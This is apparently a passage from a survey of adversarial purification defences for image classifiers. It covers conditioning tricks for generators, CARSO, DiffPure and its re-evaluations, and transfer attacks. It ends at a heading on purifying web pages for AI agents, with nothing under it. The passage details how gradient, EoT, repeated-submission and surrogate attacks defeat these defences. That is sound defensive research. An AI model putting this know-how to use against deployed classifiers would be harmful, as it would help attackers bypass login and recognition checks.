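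These gains may also come from extra data. *Visual Chain-of-Thought Diffusion Models* (2023) points out that a conditional model effectively sees more data in training, because the condition is itself data. This can't be the only reason, since conditions derived from the unlabelled images alone also helped in Bao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. But Adaloglou and colleagues took their features from a network trained on ImageNet, so part of the fivefold saving may come from those extra images.

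### Aligning a model's features during training

Side information can also enter as a training target instead of an input. Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, introduced a method of this kind, REPA, for diffusion transformers, which process a compressed image in patches. REPA adds a second task: the model's internal activations for the noisy image should predict the features that DINOv2, a recognition network trained without labels, computes from the clean one. Training minimises

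L_diffusion − λ · (1/N) Σₙ sim(yₙ, P(hₙ)),

where yₙ is DINOv2's description of patch n of the clean image and hₙ is the model's activation for the same patch of the noisy image. P is a small trainable network that makes the two comparable, sim measures their similarity, and λ sets the weight of the second task. After training, the model generates images without DINOv2.

Yu and colleagues measured speed in training iterations, using the same batch size throughout. All the models, with and without alignment, received the class label. "Guidance" in the table is a sampling method that pushes each generated image towards its label.

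| Model | Without alignment | With alignment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-XL/2 | FID 8.3 after 7 million iterations | FID 7.9 after 400,000 | 17.5 |
| DiT-XL/2 | FID 9.6 after 7 million iterations | FID 9.6 after 850,000 | 8.2 |
| SiT-XL/2 with guidance | FID 2.06 after 1,400 epochs | FID 1.96 after 200 | 7 |

The paper's headline figure is 17.5, but the saving was less than half as large for the other model or with guidance. Counting iterations also leaves out the compute needed to train DINOv2 and extract its features. Even so, the savings are probably too large to be an artefact of counting iterations.

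The choice of target clearly affected the results. For a smaller model trained for 400,000 iterations, the FID was 18.8 without alignment, 12.5 with features from a weaker recognition network and 9.7 with features from one version of DINOv2. Aligning the first 8 of the model's 24 layers worked better than aligning 16. Yu and colleagues suggest that the later layers need to be free to add fine detail.

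Later work has increased the savings. The method in *Beyond Point-Wise Matching* (2026) reached an FID of 7.17 after 400,000 iterations, compared with 7.9 for REPA, and was still ahead after a million. *Supply the Global, Supervise the Local* (2026) combines alignment with conditioning. It splits the features into a part that describes the whole image and a part that describes differences within the image. The model receives the first part as an extra input, and training keeps REPA's alignment task. This combination matched REPA's published FID in one-twentieth of the iterations and SiT's in one-seventieth, which suggests that side information used as an input adds something beyond its use as a target.

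The benefit can level off or even reverse over a long training run, according to *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), because recognition networks discard visual detail that the generator eventually has to learn. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026), the technical report on a video generator, describes switching alignment off for much the same reason once training moved to higher resolutions. A purifier could have the same problem if its classifier depends on details that the features leave out.

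### CARSO's training times

All these savings are for generators. The ratios may not carry over to a purifier, which starts from an attacked image and has to preserve what the classifier needs. Ballarin and colleagues report how long CARSO's purifier took to train on 40 GB NVIDIA A100 GPUs. The GPU-hours in the table are the elapsed time multiplied by the number of GPUs.

| Dataset | Elapsed time | Processors | GPU-hours | Share of each batch attacked |
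|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 159 minutes | 8 | 21.2 | 50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 138 minutes | 4 | 9.2 | 15% |
| TinyImageNet | 213 minutes | 8 | 28.4 | 1% |

These are modest amounts of computation, but they aren't evidence that conditioning made training faster. None of Ballarin and colleagues' ablation experiments removes the condition, so there is no unconditional purifier to compare with.

The training times also depend heavily on work other than learning to reconstruct, probably generating the attacks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of training images, of the same size, and both purifiers trained for 200 epochs, yet CIFAR-10 took more than twice as many GPU-hours. With FGSM and 40-step PGD in equal parts, each attacked image takes about 20 gradient steps on average. Averaged over all training images, attacked or not, that is roughly 10 gradient computations through the classifier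 per image for CIFAR-10 and 3 for CIFAR-100. Splitting the work among eight processors instead of four may also have been less efficient. The GPU-hours exclude the classifier's own adversarial training.

A fair control without the condition would have to keep the image encoder that CARSO discards, because otherwise the decoder would produce images unrelated to the input. An evaluator could then train both versions on the same attacked images for equal GPU-hours, including those used to compute the condition, and compare robust accuracy under an adaptive attack rather than reconstruction error.

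### When the decoder ignores one of its inputs

Premise 1 fails if the decoder doesn't use the condition, and this happens easily in a conditional VAE. *A deep dive into conditional variational autoencoders* traces the problem to β, the weight on the KL term in the training objective. Averaged over the data, the KL term is the sum of the information the code z contains about the image and its condition, and the distance between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. A larger β therefore removes information from the code. If β is too small, the code can contain everything, including the class, so the decoder doesn't need the condition c. If β is far too large, the code contains no information. An unconditional VAE trained on MNIST with β = 1,000 produced the same image for every code.

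The same source demonstrates this with points in a plane that form two clusters, one per label:

| β | Reconstruction error | Points generated from random codes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 0 | Both labels give points in the same region |
| 0.01 | About 0.02 | Points cover both clusters, but the labels overlap |
| 1 | About 1.61 | Each label gives points in its own cluster |

With β = 0, the reconstructions are nearly perfect, but the label has no effect on them. Setting β to 1 gives the label an effect, but the reconstructions become much less accurate, and those of one cluster collapse onto a narrow line. The value of the training objective doesn't show whether the decoder is using the label, so a designer has to check by changing the label and looking at the output.

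Conditioning reduces what the code must represent only if training penalises the code for duplicating the condition, and that penalty lowers accuracy. This weakens the claim that conditioning saves effort. PuVAE avoids the problem with a separate classification loss.

On the CIFAR datasets, CARSO trains without the KL term for the first 25 epochs, then raises it to full strength by epoch 34. During the first phase, the code can carry the whole image, so the decoder may hardly use the condition. The decoder has to learn to use it later, because random codes replace the informative ones at test time.

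The opposite failure is also possible in CARSO. Its condition contains 512 numbers, which may be enough to describe most of a small image. The code would then add little, and the eight reconstructions would be nearly identical. That would fit the finding that the choice of aggregation rule makes almost no difference on clean images, although Ballarin and colleagues do not report how much the reconstructions vary.

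### The cost of the condition

Computing the condition also takes time. For Adaloglou and colleagues, clustering the face images was more than 50 times faster than training the diffusion model, which took over two days on four A100 processors. Finding the best number of clusters takes longer because it requires training the generator several times. CARSO has to run a large classifier on every training image and learn to compress the classifier's activations. Ballarin and colleagues leave open whether activations from fewer layers would be enough.

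Conditioning can make purification slower even if it shortens training. CARSO runs its classifier nine times for each image, and PuVAE's purification time grows with the number of classes. An operator trains a purifier once but runs it on every input, so for a busy system, shorter training may matter less than faster purification.

The most serious drawback arises when the purifier computes its condition from an attacked input. The entropy argument depends on the relation between images and conditions in the training data, and an attacker who can change the condition breaks that relation. The decoder's reliance on the condition then makes its reconstruction worse, as with the error of 37 in the two-cluster example. CARSO's training on attacked images addresses only part of this problem, because it never includes attacks on the full system.

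### Side information used only in training

A purifier can avoid this by using the side information in training and discarding it afterwards. *RemedyGS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this to defend 3D Gaussian splatting, a method that reconstructs a scene from photographs as many small coloured blobs. The attack uses up the system's memory rather than causing a wrong label. It adds rough texture to the photographs, so that the system creates far more blobs than it needs.

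Li and colleagues trained an autoencoder as a purifier on a million pairs of clean and attacked images. Because its output tended to be blurry, they added a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish purified images from clean ones, and trained the purifier to produce images the discriminator could not tell apart from clean ones. The discriminator receives the image and, as its condition, latent codes from the purifier's encoder. After training, the purifier runs without the discriminator and takes only the image as input, so an attacker has no separate condition to manipulate.

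On one set of nine scenes, the attack raised average peak memory use from 12.1 to 24.0 gigabytes, and the defence brought it down to 10.6. Adding the discriminator brought the final pictures slightly closer to the originals, by 0.1 to 0.5 decibels in the three scenes tested. This test compares training with and without the discriminator, so it can't isolate the effect of the condition, and it measures image quality, not training speed. In Li and colleagues' derivation, the formula for the ideal discriminator doesn't depend on the condition. In theory, then, the condition could only make that ideal easier to reach, and nobody measured that benefit here.

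REPA is much better evidence that side information used only in training can save time, and the same technique could be used to train a purifier. The technique alone would not make the full system safe from an adaptive attack, as the failure of Liao and colleagues' feature-matching denoiser shows.

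## Diffusion purifiers and the part played by randomness

Diffusion models usually generate sharper images than VAEs, and many purifiers since 2022 have used them. Their many small random steps make the full system slow to run and difficult to attack properly. DiffPure, the best-known example, originally scored 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Most later tests at the same perturbation budget measured far lower accuracy, one as low as 10%. The result depends on the attack, the classifier and how many attempts the attacker gets.

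### How DiffPure works

Yoon and colleagues' purifier was a forerunner. It uses a network trained on noisy images to estimate the score, ∇log p(x), which is the direction in which an image becomes more probable fastest, and moves the input that way in repeated steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed DiffPure, which follows a diffusion model's own schedule for adding noise and then runs the model backwards to remove it. The first part takes a single calculation:

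x(t) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise.

The noise is standard normal, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as time t goes from 0 to 1. Almost nothing of the image would remain at t = 1, so DiffPure stops much earlier, at t = 0.1 in its main CIFAR-10 test.

The diffusion model then works back to t = 0. If the whole schedule has 1,000 steps, the backward step from k to k − 1 is

x_{k−1} = (x_k − β_k/√(1 − α_k) · n(x_k, k)) / √(1 − β_k) + √β_k · z.

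Here n is the network's estimate of the noise in the current image, β_k is the small amount of noise assigned to step k, and z is fresh random noise. Each step removes a little of the estimated noise and adds a little new noise. From t = 0.1, purification takes about 100 steps, and the classifier receives only the final image. Nie and colleagues used existing image generators, so DiffPure needs no training on attacks.

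They argue that the added noise washes out the perturbation, and they prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images get closer as t grows, but not how close they are at t = 0.1. There, α is about 0.90 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 steps out of 255, five times the usual attack budget of 8. But because the noise is random and an attack changes thousands of values in a coordinated way, the noise typically moves a CIFAR-10 image only about a tenth as far along the direction of the perturbation as a full-strength attack does. Most of the perturbation is therefore still there after noising, and the diffusion model has to remove it. Liu and Wei similarly conclude that noising alone shrinks perturbations by only about 10%, and that most of the purification happens in the backward steps.

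### Too little noise and too much

With very little noise, the backward process has few steps in which to change anything. In Liu and Wei's tests with fixed noise, accuracy rose from 0.1% with 10 of the 1,000 steps to 35.3% with 150 steps.

Too much noise erases an image's class. *NADD* calls the result "purification error" and illustrates it with data clustered around +1 and −1, where the backward process can take a noisy sample from one cluster to the other. If an image is a single number, exactly +1 for one class and −1 for the other, noising pushes a +1 below zero 0.1% of the time with α = 0.9, 16% with α = 0.5, and 31% with α = 0.2. Once the value is below zero, the diffusion model is more likely to turn it into −1 than +1, even without an attack.

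Nie and colleagues found this trade-off in practice. Clean accuracy fell steadily as t increased, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. They used t = 0.15 for ImageNet and up to 0.5 for face photographs, where the perturbation budget was four times as large. The best t also depends on the attack used to find it. Under a stronger attack on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy kept rising until t = 0.2.

### The original results

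Attacking DiffPure requires gradients through every reverse diffusion step, and storing all the intermediate results takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation alongside the diffusion equation and needs only a fixed amount of memory. They combined it with AutoAttack, averaged the gradients over 20 random runs, and tested 512 images.

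On CIFAR-10, DiffPure scored 70.64%, against 65.24% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design without extra data. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, the corresponding figures with a ResNet-50 were 40.93% and 37.89%. DiffPure's lead was larger on attacks the classifier had not been trained against. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained against L∞ attacks kept 49.0% accuracy under those attacks but only 4.8% when the attacker shifted pixels instead of changing their values. DiffPure scored 70.0% and 55.0% on the same two types of attack.

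Nie and colleagues also compared generative models as purifiers for a classifier that detects eyeglasses in face photographs. Under BPDA with EoT, the classifier's accuracy was 0% with a VAE, 75% with the best generative adversarial network and 90.6% with DiffPure.

In an ablation that deserved more attention than it got, Nie and colleagues replaced the random backward process with an equivalent one that adds no new noise. Clean accuracy rose from 89.0% to 90.8%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They suggested that the deterministic version was less robust because it had less randomness.

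### Three re-evaluations

Three papers attacked DiffPure again: *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023), *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) and *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025). The table gives DiffPure's CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 8/255. The larger classifier is a WideResNet-70-16 and the smaller one is a WideResNet-28-10.

| Test | Classifier | What the figure counts | Accuracy |
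|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022: AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | Smaller | One purification per image | 70.64% |
| 2023: PGD, approximate gradients | Smaller | One purification per image | 46.84% |
| 2023: PGD, approximate gradients | Larger | One purification per image | 51.13% |
| 2024: PGD | Larger | Average over ten purifications | 52.73% |
| 2024: selective attack | Larger | Average over ten purifications | 42.54% |
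| 2024: selective attack | Larger | All ten must be correct | 22.66% |
| 2025: AutoAttack, corrected gradients | Larger | All ten must be correct | 17.19% |
| 2025: AutoAttack, corrected gradients | Larger | Majority of ten must be correct | 39.45% |

Better gradients produced the first large drop in DiffPure's accuracy under attack. The adjoint method is exact in theory but relies on a numerical solver whose errors can distort the gradient. Lee and Kim instead attacked a surrogate that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. Using PGD with 20 random runs per step, adjoint gradients left DiffPure at 74.38% and the surrogate's gradients left it at 46.84%. AutoAttack was less effective than PGD here, leaving 63.60% even with the surrogate's gradients. Lee and Kim also reduced Yoon and colleagues' purifier to 33.48%, almost the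 same as Croce and colleagues had found.

Other groups reached nearly the same figure for DiffPure. *DiffAttack* (2023), which adds a loss at intermediate steps of the purification, reduced its robust accuracy to 46.88%, and *ADBM* (2024), using PGD with full gradients, reduced it to 45.83%. *ADBM* reports that more iterations or more random runs did not strengthen the attack. At that point, about 46% seemed a reasonable estimate.

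Wang and colleagues changed both the attack and how results were counted. EoT averages gradients over random purifications of an image, but if those purifications have different weaknesses, their gradients point in different directions and the average may suit none of them. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate which purifications share a weakness, give those more weight in the average, and repeat the estimate as the attack proceeds. Average accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower under this attack than under PGD.

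The next 20 points come from counting an image as correct only if it is classified correctly after every purification. This standard matters because an attacker trying to get past a login check can submit the same image several times and needs only one success. An image that the system gets right in 90% of purifications has only a 35% chance of being classified correctly in all ten of ten attempts. Even on clean images, DiffPure's accuracy was 91.0% on average, but it classified only 76.6% correctly in all ten purifications.

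Purification also weakened adversarially trained classifiers, although Nie and colleagues had reported that adding DiffPure to such a classifier improved its robust accuracy. In Lee and Kim's test, one scored 69.0% alone, 58.2% with diffusion purification at t = 0.1 and 53.0% at t = 0.2. Wang and colleagues found the same effect in most of the combinations they tested, and Räber and colleagues' compressors also had it.

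### Guidance gives the attacker a second path

Guided purifiers try to avoid the noise trade-off by conditioning the backward process on the input. At every step, GDMP, from 2022, measures the distance between the image it is restoring and the input, and moves the image closer to the input. It can then use a lot of noise without losing the image's content. But if the input has been attacked, the guidance pulls the result back towards the attacked image.

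The input now affects the output in two ways, through the noisy starting image and through the guidance. BPDA, which treats the whole purifier as the identity, follows neither properly. Lee and Kim compared GDMP with and without guidance on CIFAR-10:

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | BPDA | PGD with EoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Squared pixel error | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
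| Structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Under BPDA, guidance improves clean accuracy and does not seem to reduce robustness. Under the stronger attack, the version with the best clean accuracy has almost no robustness. PuVAE and CARSO have the same problem, where the purifier also computes its condition from the attacked input.

The size of the effect is less certain. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured 40.8% without guidance, 41.0% with pixel-error guidance and 38.2% with structural-similarity guidance. It used 20 steps of PGD and 10 random runs, whereas Lee and Kim used 200 steps and 20 runs. The weaker attack may have missed the second path. *DiffBreak* supports this reading, since it found that earlier attack programs left out the gradient through the guidance.

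Better guidance may make diffusion purifiers more robust. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) uses Lee and Kim's protocol to compare no guidance, ordinary guidance and guidance designed to be robust, and reports that the robust guidance increases robust accuracy by 17.22%.

MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise, so the input affects the result only through the guidance, much as it affects CARSO's reconstructions only through the activations. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%, higher than most classifiers with a purifier achieve on unattacked images. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which standard software does not do by default. According to Kassis and colleagues, the attack in the original evaluation therefore had no meaningful gradient to follow. When they restored the missing derivatives,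 they reduced accuracy to 2.73%.

That comparison exaggerates the fall, because the 2.73% counts only images for which all 128 purifications were correct. If each purification of an image failed independently 3% of the time, only 2% of images would pass such a test. The majority vote's accuracy, 25.78%, is a fairer figure to compare with 92.67%. It still means that the attack fooled the system in at least half of the purifications for about three quarters of the test set, so MimicDiffusion's robustness was mostly an illusion.

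### What DiffBreak corrected

Kassis and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 test uses 256 images, 100 iterations of AutoAttack and ten random purifications at each iteration. It recomputes intermediate results during backpropagation instead of storing them, a standard way to save memory. They found several mistakes in earlier programs that did this:

- Rounding made the diffusion model run at slightly different times in the forward and backward calculations.
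- Some programs averaged over too few random runs, because they processed them one at a time.
- For guided purifiers, the backward calculation ignored the guidance or used different random noise.

The corrections lowered accuracy most for GDMP. With full gradients and the all-ten rule, Wang and colleagues had measured 36.91% for GDMP and 31.05% for DiffPure (*DiffBreak* swaps these two figures). With corrected gradients, the accuracies fell to 7.03% for GDMP and 17.19% for DiffPure. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy was 30% to 33%, depending on the classifier.

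When only one purification counted, the corrected gradients made less difference than Kassis and colleagues suggest. Their attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05%, slightly above Lee and Kim's 46.84%, though it needed only 10 steps. Kassis and colleagues compare their result with 62.11%, which they attribute to Liu and colleagues. However, Liu and colleagues report that figure for a version of DiffPure with extra adversarial training, and they report 55.96% for the ordinary version.

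The all-ten figures should also be read with care because the test checks ten new purifications at every iteration and stops at the first error. Over 100 iterations, an image can have up to 1,000 chances to fail. An image with a 1% chance of failure each time would survive ten purifications 90% of the time, but would almost never survive 1,000. A cleaner measurement would be to save the final attacked image and purify it ten more times.

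A majority vote is much less sensitive to this. If each purification is right 90% of the time, the chance that six or more out of ten are wrong in at least one of 100 rounds is about 1.5%. DiffPure's 39.45% is therefore the most informative figure in the study, though with 256 images it has a margin of error of about 6 points. The attack made the majority vote wrong for more than half of the images that the system normally gets right.

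Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack limited by how different an image looks rather than by how much each pixel changes. Under majority voting, it reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. These figures aren't comparable with those for a fixed ε.

### Does the attack target the diffusion model?

*DiffBreak* also contains a theorem that describes gradient attacks as "modifying the parameters" of the diffusion model. Kassis and colleagues use it to draw the strong conclusion that these attacks target the diffusion model rather than the classifier, and turn the purifier into a generator of adversarial images.

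The derivation starts with the probability that the full system is wrong. Write τ for one complete random path from the noisy image to the purified image x̂. Then

Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong | x̂) · p(τ | x) dτ.

The input x appears only in the probability of each path, because the classifier's error on a given x̂ doesn't depend on how x̂ came about. Differentiating therefore gives

∇Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong | x̂) · ∇ₓp(τ | x) dτ.

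The classifier's gradient has disappeared, and only the purifier's behaviour seems to change.

But one can write the same gradient another way. If the random noise stays fixed while x changes, the chain rule gives

∇Q(x) = E[Jᵀ · ∇P(wrong | x̂)],

where J records how the purified image moves when the input moves. The classifier's gradient is back, multiplied by the purifier's. Under the theorem's smoothness conditions the two expressions are equal, so neither shows that the attack is aimed at one part of the system rather than the other.

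Suppose, for example, that the "purifier" only adds random noise and has no diffusion model. The first expression still holds and still doesn't contain the classifier's gradient. By the theorem's logic, the attack would then be targeting the noise. But the noise contains nothing to exploit, and the chain rule shows that the attack follows the classifier's average gradient.

The diffusion model's weights also never change. Kassis and colleagues write the parameters as depending on x, but acknowledge in their proof sketch that the attack doesn't modify them explicitly. The network's output changes because its input has changed, as it would in any network. The theorem also doesn't establish how often an attack within a given budget succeeds. It would still hold for certified denoising, where no attack within a certain distance can change the answer.

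A diffusion model only approximates a projection onto natural images, and an attacker can look for inputs where the approximation is poor. The composition argument therefore applies to diffusion purifiers too, although many people had thought them exempt. The theorem corrects the many arguments for diffusion purification that treat the model as a fixed projection, which an attacker can only try to evade. The evidence that DiffPure is vulnerable comes from the experiments, which would be just as convincing without the theorem.

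Kassis and colleagues argue that special attacks such as Wang and colleagues' are unnecessary once the gradients are correct. Under majority voting on DiffPure, the special attack reduced accuracy to 38.28% and the ordinary one to 39.45%, a difference of three images out of 256. On GDMP the special attack did clearly worse. But under the all-ten rule on DiffPure, the special attack reduced accuracy to 10.16% and the ordinary one only to 17.19%, a difference of 18 images. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to chance, which seems too hasty.

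### Purified images move away from the originals

If DiffPure worked by undoing the perturbation, purified images should be closer to the clean originals than the attacked images were. Nie and colleagues wrote that their purified images match the clean ones, and they derived an upper bound on the distance between them. The bound is the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t, so it is smallest with no purification. For CIFAR-10 at t = 0.1, one of these terms alone is more than seven times as large as the largest possible perturbation.

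In Liu and Wei's tests, purification left attacked CIFAR-10 images more than three times as far from the originals as before. It also increased the distance on ImageNet, under several kinds of attack and even for random noise. Less random versions increased the distance too, but by less. Purification lowered the score on a standard measure of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1, from 0.965 to 0.796, so the purified images look less like the originals than the attacked ones did.

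They also tested the weaker idea that purification makes attacked images more like clean images as a group. Purification did reduce the FID between the two sets, but across purifiers and noise levels, a lower FID did not reliably go with higher robust accuracy.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) maps how purifiers respond to small changes and presents a similar view. In most places, purification weakened or redirected a change rather than fully removing it. The maps also help to explain why BPDA performs so poorly against diffusion purifiers. Blurring and JPEG compression leave a clean image nearly unchanged, so the identity is a fair approximation of them, but a diffusion purifier changes an image substantially even when there is nothing to remove.

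### Is the randomness doing the work?

Liu and colleagues propose that diffusion purifiers resist attacks mainly because the attacker can't predict the noise. To test this, they gave the attacker more and more of the random numbers the purifier would use. They compared a version that adds random noise both at the start and during the backward steps with one that adds it only at the start.

When the attacker learned the initial noise, the version with noise only at the start lost almost all its robustness. The version that also had noise in the backward steps kept much of its robustness until the attacker knew that noise too. If the initial noise washed out the perturbation, the two versions should have reacted in the same way. Both lost most of their robustness once nothing remained random to the attacker. Liu and Wei give the resulting accuracy as 16.8%, compared with 23.7% in their own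 version of the experiment.

The purifier's random noise affects its output far more than the adversarial perturbation does. In Liu and Wei's measurements, the noise caused about 170 times as much variance in the purified image as small changes to the input. Each draw of noise in effect produces a different purifier, vulnerable to perturbations in a different direction. Attacks computed for two different draws had an average correlation of only 0.08, and an attack computed for one draw left accuracy at 77.4% when tested on another. Averaging over draws with expectation over transformation (EoT) produced attacks whose correlation with the best attack for the actual draw was higher, but still only 0.17.

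Liu and Wei explain the consequence geometrically. Around a typical image, a perturbation causes an error only if it goes far enough in one harmful direction, and movement at right angles to that direction hardly matters. With a correlation of 0.17, only about a sixth of the attack's length lies in the harmful direction. In their experiments on the classifier alone, accuracy dropped sharply as they rotated a random perturbation towards this direction, as expected from this geometry.

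The protection works against an attacker who gets one attempt and can't predict the noise. It is weaker against someone who can submit an image repeatedly, and it could vanish if the attacker learned the random number generator's seed, which Liu and colleagues consider a realistic possibility.

Majority voting can help separate the two explanations. A vote over many purifications is close to the average that EoT attacks, so EoT is optimized against nearly the right target, and chance has little effect on the classification. DiffPure's 39.45% under a vote is far below its original 70.64% but above the 17% to 24% that remain when the attacker knows the noise. Averaging over random purifications may therefore provide some robustness of its own. However, the studies used different classifiers and diffusion models, and a better attack could still lower the 39.45%.

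### Later designs and comparable figures

To improve the purifier itself rather than rely on randomness, Liu and colleagues trained the diffusion model further on adversarial perturbations. Diffusion models are designed to remove normally distributed noise, and perturbations aren't normally distributed, so they replaced the values in each perturbation with random normal values in the same rank order. They then trained the model to remove the result along with ordinary noise. DiffPure's accuracy rose from 55.96% to 62.11%, and the model also did better when the attacker knew all the noise, so the gain didn't come only from randomness. On ImageNet, accuracy under their strongest attack rose only from 35.3% to 35.8%.

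*ADBM* also trains for the task, learning a "bridge" from noisy attacked images back to clean ones, whereas an ordinary diffusion model learns only to generate images. *NADD* proposes a different way to use more noise while losing less of the picture. Liu and Wei note that researchers have also reported gains with flow-matching models, which learn a direct path from noise to images, but that nobody had yet checked whether these models compress perturbations in the same way.

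*DBLP* is one of several purifiers that try to run faster by shortening the backward process. Simply skipping steps lowers accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, clean and robust accuracy were 85.9% and 47.3% with 100 backward steps, 81.5% and 45.2% with 20, and 49.5% and 21.8% with 5. A fast purifier therefore needs to be trained to work in few steps. Using only one or a few steps also lets evaluators compute exact gradients through the purifier without running out of memory.

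Published accuracies for such designs are comparable only if the tests use the same ε and classifier, compute gradients through the whole purifier, including any guidance, use similar numbers of attack steps and random runs, and count errors by the same rule. A difference in any of these can change the result by more than the gains that new designs usually report. For DiffPure, Liu and colleagues' accuracy figure fell from 55.96% to 48.93% when the attack went from 20 steps and 10 random runs to 200 steps and 20 runs.

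The longer attack is also the one Lee and Kim recommend, which allows a rough comparison on CIFAR-10 with the smaller classifier:

| Defence | Accuracy under 200-step PGD with 20 random runs |
|---|---|
| DiffPure, 2023 test | 46.84% |
| DiffPure, 2024 test | 48.93% |
| DiffPure with adversarially trained diffusion model | 55.76% |
| Eight purifications with gradually increasing noise | 55.82% |

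Lee and Kim designed the last of these themselves. Even here the match may not be exact, because Kassis and colleagues describe Liu and colleagues' test as counting an error if any of 20 final purifications is misclassified. The best adversarially trained classifier in Lee and Kim's comparison, which classifies an image in a single pass, scored 66.01% under PGD, about 10 points higher than either improved purifier.

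The stronger test took Liu and colleagues about seven days on eight graphics processors for 1,024 ImageNet images. This running time explains why so many evaluations use a few hundred images or a shorter attack. A high score against a short attack is weak evidence that a new diffusion purifier works.

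## What purifiers achieve against weaker attackers, and what can be guaranteed

The attacks that lowered the scores of diffusion purifiers mostly used gradients through the purifier. Many real attackers can't compute these gradients, because they don't have the purifier's weights or don't know that one is in use. Purifiers offer some protection against such attackers, but less than tests with oblivious attacks suggest. Another line of work uses noise and voting to prove that no sufficiently small change can alter the system's answer.

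### Which secrets a defender can keep

An operator might try to hide the purifier's existence, its design, its weights or its random numbers. The design usually comes from a published paper, and the weights are often public too, since many diffusion purifiers use image generators that anyone can download. Even if an operator trains a private purifier, an attacker can build a similar one and use it to craft the attack, which is how Carlini and Wagner broke MagNet.

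Random numbers are easier to protect, because the system can use an unpredictable generator to draw new ones for every image. But keeping them secret helps only if the attacker has to succeed on one particular run.

### Repeated attempts

If an image fools one run of a randomised purifier with probability p, it fools at least one of n independent runs with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a purifier stops an attack 95% of the time, the probability that at least one of 20 independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

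The formula uses the failure rate of the individual image, which can be very different from the average. If 5% of images always fail and the rest never do, the average is also 5%, but resubmitting an image gains the attacker nothing. DiffPure falls between this case and one where every image has the same failure rate. If every clean image had the same 9% risk of error, only 39% would be classified correctly after all ten purifications. Wang and colleagues measured 76.6%, so a minority of images must account for most of the errors.

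An operator can limit attempts at a login page, for example. Reusing the same noise whenever the same image comes back doesn't help much, because an attacker can change one pixel by one step and get new noise. Voting over several runs helps if p, the chance that a single run fails, is below one half. With p = 0.05, a majority vote over nine runs fails about once in 30,000 times. But if a better attack raises p to 0.6, the vote fails 73% of the time, compared with 60% for a single run.

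### Attacks that carry over from one purifier to another

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tests an attacker who knows the classifier but has no access to the purifier in front of it and never queries the real system. The attacker builds a surrogate from the same ResNet-50 classifier and a fast diffusion purifier with three denoising steps. They then run 40 steps of PGD through it at ε = 4/255, averaging the gradient over five random draws. This takes 2.3 minutes per image.

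The table gives the results for ImageNet-type photographs. "Ordinary PGD" ignores purifiers altogether.

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Success of ordinary PGD | Success of transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 87.6% |
| Mean filter | 87.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 89.0% | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 89.4% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 95.2% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
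| MimicDiffusion | 92.4% | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 95.4% | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| Divide-and-Conquer (diffusion) | 95.6% | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 97.8% | 6.2% | 91.2% |

The published averages, which include the undefended classifier, are 93.5% clean accuracy, 25.7% success for ordinary PGD and 80.4% for the transferred attack. For the eight purifiers alone, they are 92.7%, 16.5% and 79.5%. The success rates count any wrong answer, so they appear to include images that the classifier gets wrong after purification even without an attack. Such errors affect up to 13% of images for the mean filter but only 2% to 8% for the diffusion purifiers, which is far too few to explain the results.

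Attack success depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. Attacks made through the mean filter succeeded against DiffPure only 7.4% of the time, probably because they relied on details that a stronger purifier removes. An attack that used BPDA through the diffusion surrogate succeeded only 15.8% of the time.

The attacker didn't know the target's random numbers either. Attacks using gradients from a single draw of the surrogate fooled DiffPure 49.0% of the time. Averaging over five draws raised this to 63.6%, and ten draws raised it to 67.4% but took about nine times as long. Keeping the seed private therefore didn't prevent the attack. Choosing one of the eight purifiers at random for each image wouldn't have helped much, since the same attack would still have had an average success rate of about 79.5%.

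At ε = 8/255, the transferred attack succeeded at least 97% of the time against every purifier. At 16/255 it always succeeded, though changes of that size can cause errors just by damaging the picture. In a stricter test at 16/255, the attacker had to make the classifier output a chosen label, which random damage rarely does. These attacks succeeded 66.0% of the time against DiffPure.

An important limit of these results is that the surrogate and the target shared a classifier. In the same study, ordinary PGD attacks at 4/255 were transferred from ResNet-50 to three other standard classifiers without purifiers, and only 2.8% succeeded on average. Keeping the classifier private may therefore protect a system more than keeping the purifier private. But many operators use a public classifier, which leaves only the purifier secret.

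### Purifying web pages for AI agents

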